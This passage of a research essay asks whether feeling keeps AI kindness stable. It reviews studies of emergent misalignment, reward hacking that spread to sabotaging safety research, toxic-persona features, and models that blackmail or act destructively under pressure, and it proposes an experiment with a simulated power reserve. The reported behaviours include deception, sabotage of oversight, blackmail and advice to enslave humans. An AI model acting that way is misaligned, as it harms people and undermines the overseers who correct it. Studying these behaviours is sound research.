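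Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the assistant is well-meaning rather than malicious. A malicious assistant would hide a security flaw in half of its programs, and a well-meaning one would leave a flaw in 5 per cent. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds of malice by ten. After two, the odds are about even, and after three, the probability of malice is about 91 per cent. But if the user asked for flawed code, both characters would write it, and the odds would stay at 99 to 1. Training doesn't literally do this calculation, but the example shows how a few replies could change the assistant's character and why the reason for a reply matters.

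The post describes two odd results that fit this account. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also answered other questions as if it were in the nineteenth century, and gave the number of US states as 38. Another model, trained to answer like the good Terminator of the second film, behaved like the evil one from the first film when told the year was 1984.

On this view, a model's kindness can be stable without any feeling behind it, as long as the evidence keeps pointing to a kind character. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the post, suggests that longer and more intensive post-training could make models less like the characters they learned from text. This partly overlaps with Byrnes's concern about the future.

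### Bad training that spreads

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after a model is trained on a narrow set of bad examples. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, and *Nature* published their study in January 2026. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press summary, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful or misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, for example, the trained model suggested that AI should enslave humans.

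In the control experiments, the apparent intention behind the code mattered. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise when Betley's team trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The persona account predicts this, since a teacher who demonstrates a security flaw isn't malicious.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misconduct, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

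They then compared the model's internal activity before and after training. One feature that had become more active also responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original GPT-4o made it misbehave, and subtracting it from the retrained models made them misbehave less. This is good evidence that the training strengthened a character the model had already learned.

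When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers, it too became broadly misaligned, and sometimes wrote that it was playing a "bad boy" persona. A reward gives the model much less information than a written example does, so they suggest that the bad character was easy to find because the model already had some representation of it.

Most of the damage was also easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5 per cent. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviour stayed above its original level. The model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so good advice in a different subject seems to have suppressed the general misalignment more than it corrected the tendency to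 write insecure code.

In another 2025 study, Anthropic found that a model which learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Anthropic's remedy was to explicitly ask the model to cheat during training. Cheating on request was then weak evidence about the assistant's character, and the other misconduct disappeared. In related work, Anthropic found that longer training sometimes weakened the technique's effect, and that effective wording may be hard to choose in advance.

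Wang and colleagues saw a narrower change when they trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. The model became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but gave no misaligned answers in their main test. So training a model to cheat does not always make it broadly misaligned, although in both studies the misconduct spread beyond the original task.

A model's character can change even without further training. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put eight examples of bad advice about money or extreme sports into a prompt and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 were susceptible to this kind of change. The framing of the examples affected the result.

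A fairly small amount of training changed the models' character, which confirms one prediction of the hypothesis that feeling keeps kindness stable. But the persona account predicts the same thing, and it also explains why training on code written for educational purposes, or on cheating that was requested, did no such damage. Warmth training also made models agree with more false beliefs, which may be a milder case of training one trait and changing others.

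### Would a person change this much?

Anthropic compares its remedy to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. The child learns to act, rather than learning to bully as they would if adults praised real bullying. The analogy is plausible, but it is not experimental evidence. To test people as Betley's team tested GPT-4o, researchers would have to train volunteers to sabotage thousands of programs belonging to strangers, then check whether the volunteers had become cruel in other parts of their lives.

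There is reason to expect a smaller change in people. A model learns from text which traits tend to go together across different people, and someone who hides flaws in a client's software is probably more dishonest than average in other ways. But hiding flaws wouldn't necessarily make an honest programmer dishonest about everything. If her employer threatened to sack her unless she did it, she might hate the work and still be a loving parent and a reliable friend. When training rewards a model for the same behaviour, the model can shift to a different kind of character, so that its other traits change too.

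Guilt might also lead a person to behave well again after a lapse. In the visual task described earlier, people took on more of a partner's pain when they alone had made the mistake. But the programmer's memories, friends and reputation would also help keep her behaviour stable, so that stability wouldn't show that bodily feeling was responsible.

People can also be hard to change for the better. Byrnes claims that psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about others only taught them to fake empathy more convincingly. If he is right, GPT-4o differs from people both in how quickly bad examples spoiled it and in how quickly 120 good ones restored it.

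### Do models inherit biases that come from feeling?

Omission bias is a preference for letting harm happen over causing it, even when acting would do less harm. Someone with this bias might refuse to vaccinate a town's children because the vaccine would kill one child, even though the disease would otherwise kill ten. Causing a death may feel worse than allowing one, which would make the bias a useful test of whether models learn the effects of feeling from text.

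Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found a stronger omission bias in language models than in people (*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*). An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes giving 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models gave more altruistic answers than the people did when self-interest conflicted with the greater good, but the models usually recommended doing nothing when a moral rule conflicted with saving more lives.

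Most of the models also tended to answer "no", however the researchers worded the question. For example, a model might answer "no" both when asked whether a woman should report her colleague and when asked whether she should keep quiet. People didn't show this tendency. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases remained strong in more realistic dilemmas, where the human participants showed neither.

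Learning from text only partly explains these results. A model that simply copied people should show about as much omission bias as they do, and should not favour answering "no" if they don't. Chatbot training is a more likely source of the extra bias, because developers teach models to refuse risky requests and doing nothing often looks safe. As in the dictator game, the models gave up nothing by choosing more altruistically than people.

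The identifiable victim effect would provide a clearer test. People often give more to help one named child shown in a photograph than to help many children described only by a number. The usual explanation is that a single person arouses more feeling. Researchers could give models a budget that the models needed for their own work, then compare how much of it they gave up for the one child and for the many. If models favoured the named child as strongly as people do, they would have acquired the pattern without the feeling that is supposed to cause it.

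In a related bias, people tend to judge a victim of wrongdoing as more moral than someone in the same story who was not harmed. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found the same tendency in models. On a nine-point scale of moral character, being a victim of minor harm raised ratings by 0.5 points for DeepSeek V3.1, close to the human figure, and by 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But none of the models showed a second human tendency, to think less well of victims who had earlier consented to something related. Models may absorb only some human biases about victims, or post-training may remove those that look like blaming the victim.

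Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Road Rage Against the Machine* that people and language models both tend to blame driverless cars. They suggest that models can learn such judgments from human writing. Models have no experience of sharing a road with these cars, so this looks like a clear case of a bias learned from text, though it isn't certain that strong feeling causes the bias in people.

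Self-preference is a more striking example, because models showed a human-like bias that followed the identity they were given. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models strongly favoured their own names in tests of association. Without being told who they were, some models were confused about their identity, and both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash claimed to be Claude 2.0. Telling models their true identity restored the preference, and telling them a false one shifted the preference to that identity. A person's self-regard does not transfer to a stranger when someone calls them by the stranger's name.

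### Knowing what is right and doing it

People with psychopathy, and many adults with prefrontal damage, know moral rules but break them. If models are like them, a model should judge other people's choices well but behave badly when it has to act itself. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes a direct way to measure this. Researchers ask a model what someone else should do in a situation, then put the model in a matching situation as an agent and compare its action with its earlier answer.

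*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) examines a similar gap in decisions about who should receive medical care. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the gap widens sharply when models act on their own, particularly when their goals conflict or others put pressure on them. Under these conditions, some models that had scored well on tests of moral judgment acted destructively.

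But people have bodies and show the same gap between moral judgment and moral action. *Principled Under Pressure* notes that the relation between the two has been a central problem in moral psychology since Augusto Blasi's 1980 review. A gap in models would support the feeling hypothesis only if it were larger than the gap in people facing the same choices with as much to lose.

*Principled Under Pressure* also suggests a cause unrelated to bodies. It cites evidence that a model develops a broad understanding of morality during pretraining, but that its refusals depend on a mechanism added in post-training that uses only a narrow part of that understanding. The study's subtitle attributes the difference between acting and not acting on a moral judgment to post-training. If that is correct, developers could get models to act on their moral judgments more often without giving them anything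 like a bodily feeling.

The prediction about repair is harder to assess, because in Mohammadi and Yavari's survival game the guilt message prompted the agents to make amends. A better test would be to let an agent cause harm by accident, without mentioning the harm to it, and see whether it came back to fix it when it could have carried on with its task.

### Teaching reasons

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* provides the best evidence that text alone can narrow the gap between knowing and acting. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and averaged how often it misbehaved. They then trained copies of it on different sets of examples:

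| What the training examples showed | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|
| No added examples | 22% |
| An AI behaving well in similar situations | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| An AI advising users about their own dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final revision | 19% |

Training on roughly 10,000 examples of good behaviour alone made little difference, although the examples closely resembled the test. Adding reasons to them made a large difference. Training on examples of advice was the most surprising success, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it. This set had 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the largest set of situations similar to the test. A model trained on it also did better in a broader set of safety tests.

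In the final revision, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to agree more closely with the document in which Anthropic sets out Claude's intended character. Without this step, most of the benefit disappeared. The revised advice may have worked because it contained more explanation, because it was better advice, or because it portrayed a more consistent character. The comparison cannot separate these possibilities, so it is uncertain whether the reasons given in the advice produced the benefit.

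The researchers also wrote roughly 12,000 stories in which an AI set healthy boundaries or stayed calm in a difficult conversation, often with a description of its thoughts. Adding these stories to other documents about Claude's character cut misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological detail mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

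These results count against the strong claim that a model without feeling can't extend good conduct to new situations. But declining to blackmail someone is a low standard of kindness, and the tests did not require the model to give up anything for another person. The character was also incomplete. Models trained this way answered differently when asked what Claude thought than when asked what they thought, and the difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

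The results also do not answer Byrnes's worry about tasks that reward success by any means. The improvement survived further reinforcement learning, but the researchers had chosen tasks that reward harmlessness. Anthropic's team says its methods would not necessarily stop a model from learning to cheat where cheating is rewarded.

### Why these comparisons don't isolate the body

A nurse who apologises for a mistake differs in at least four ways from a model that doesn't apologise. She grew up among people who corrected her, whereas the model learned from text and ratings. She will remember the patient tomorrow, she could lose her job or her colleagues' respect, and her body may tighten with guilt. Any of these differences could explain the apology, so comparing her with the model can't show how much the body contributes.

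Comparing models with one another removes some of these differences, but none of the models in the experiments on emergent misalignment, omission bias and moral reasoning had bodily needs. These experiments can show that training changes how models behave, but not whether a body would have made them kinder or more selfish, or by how much.

Nobody can raise identical children with and without hunger, and studying people with unusual bodies is only a partial substitute. Patients with autonomic failure, for example, had ordinary bodies until middle age. With models, researchers can at least copy the same network and change one thing.

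### An experiment that could

Suppose that researchers gave copies of one model a power reserve that lasted from day to day. Working would drain it and resting would restore it. When it ran low, the model would work more slowly, and at zero it would stop until somebody recharged it. This would be a simple form of the internal state that Kadambi and colleagues propose. The text-only copies would see the same number rise and fall, but it would have no effect on them. Five groups would allow researchers to separate several explanations:

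| Group | During training | During the test |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve throughout | Working reserve | Working reserve |
| Reserve removed | Working reserve | None |
| Reserve added | None | Working reserve |
| Text only | Number with no effect | Number with no effect |
| No reserve | None | None |

All the groups would get the same prosocial training, such as sharing supplies with a partner and explaining why. The copies with a working reserve would also have to learn to manage it, which might change them in other ways, so the text-only copies should get the same practice and the same rewards for keeping their number in range. The groups without a number could practise managing somebody else's budget.

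The test would use situations absent from the training. An agent might have to abandon a nearly finished task to warn a stranger about a dangerous error, or admit a mistake that nobody had noticed. Helping must lead to something every group has learned to avoid, such as a lower score on the agent's own task. If helping only used up power, the copies without a reserve would lose nothing by it and would look generous for that reason alone. Separate trials could make helping drain the reserve.

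Researchers would also ask each group what someone else should do in the same situations, to test whether a reserve narrows the gap between judgment and action. They could let the agents cause harm by accident and record whether the agents repaired it without a reminder. They could then train every group on insecure code and count how many examples it took before misconduct spread. If feeling stabilises kindness, and a working reserve partly substitutes for feeling, the copies with a reserve should need more examples before their misconduct spreads.

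The groups match the three kinds of dependence set out at the start. If copies that lost their reserve before the test still helped more than those that never had one, the reserve would have mattered during development. If only copies with a working reserve during the test helped more, it would matter at the moment of acting. Varying how full the reserve was would show whether it only strengthened or weakened their kindness. If the text-only copies helped as much as those with a working reserve, a description of a need would have been enough.

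The reserve might also make the models less kind, as an agent's own needs did in the food-sharing formula. To test the effect of coupling separately, researchers could give half of the copies in each group an extra reward for relieving a partner's shortage. If this reward increased helping equally in models with and without a reserve, the result would support Byrnes's idea of a social reward and suggest that such a reward can work without a body.

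Each group would need many separately trained copies, because a single copy might turn out unusually generous by chance, and testing it on more choices would not correct for that. Even then, a power reserve is far simpler than a body with pain, hormones and a beating heart, so a richer set of needs might matter even if the reserve made no difference. If the reserve did make models kinder, researchers would know that having something at stake had helped, but not whether the models felt anything.
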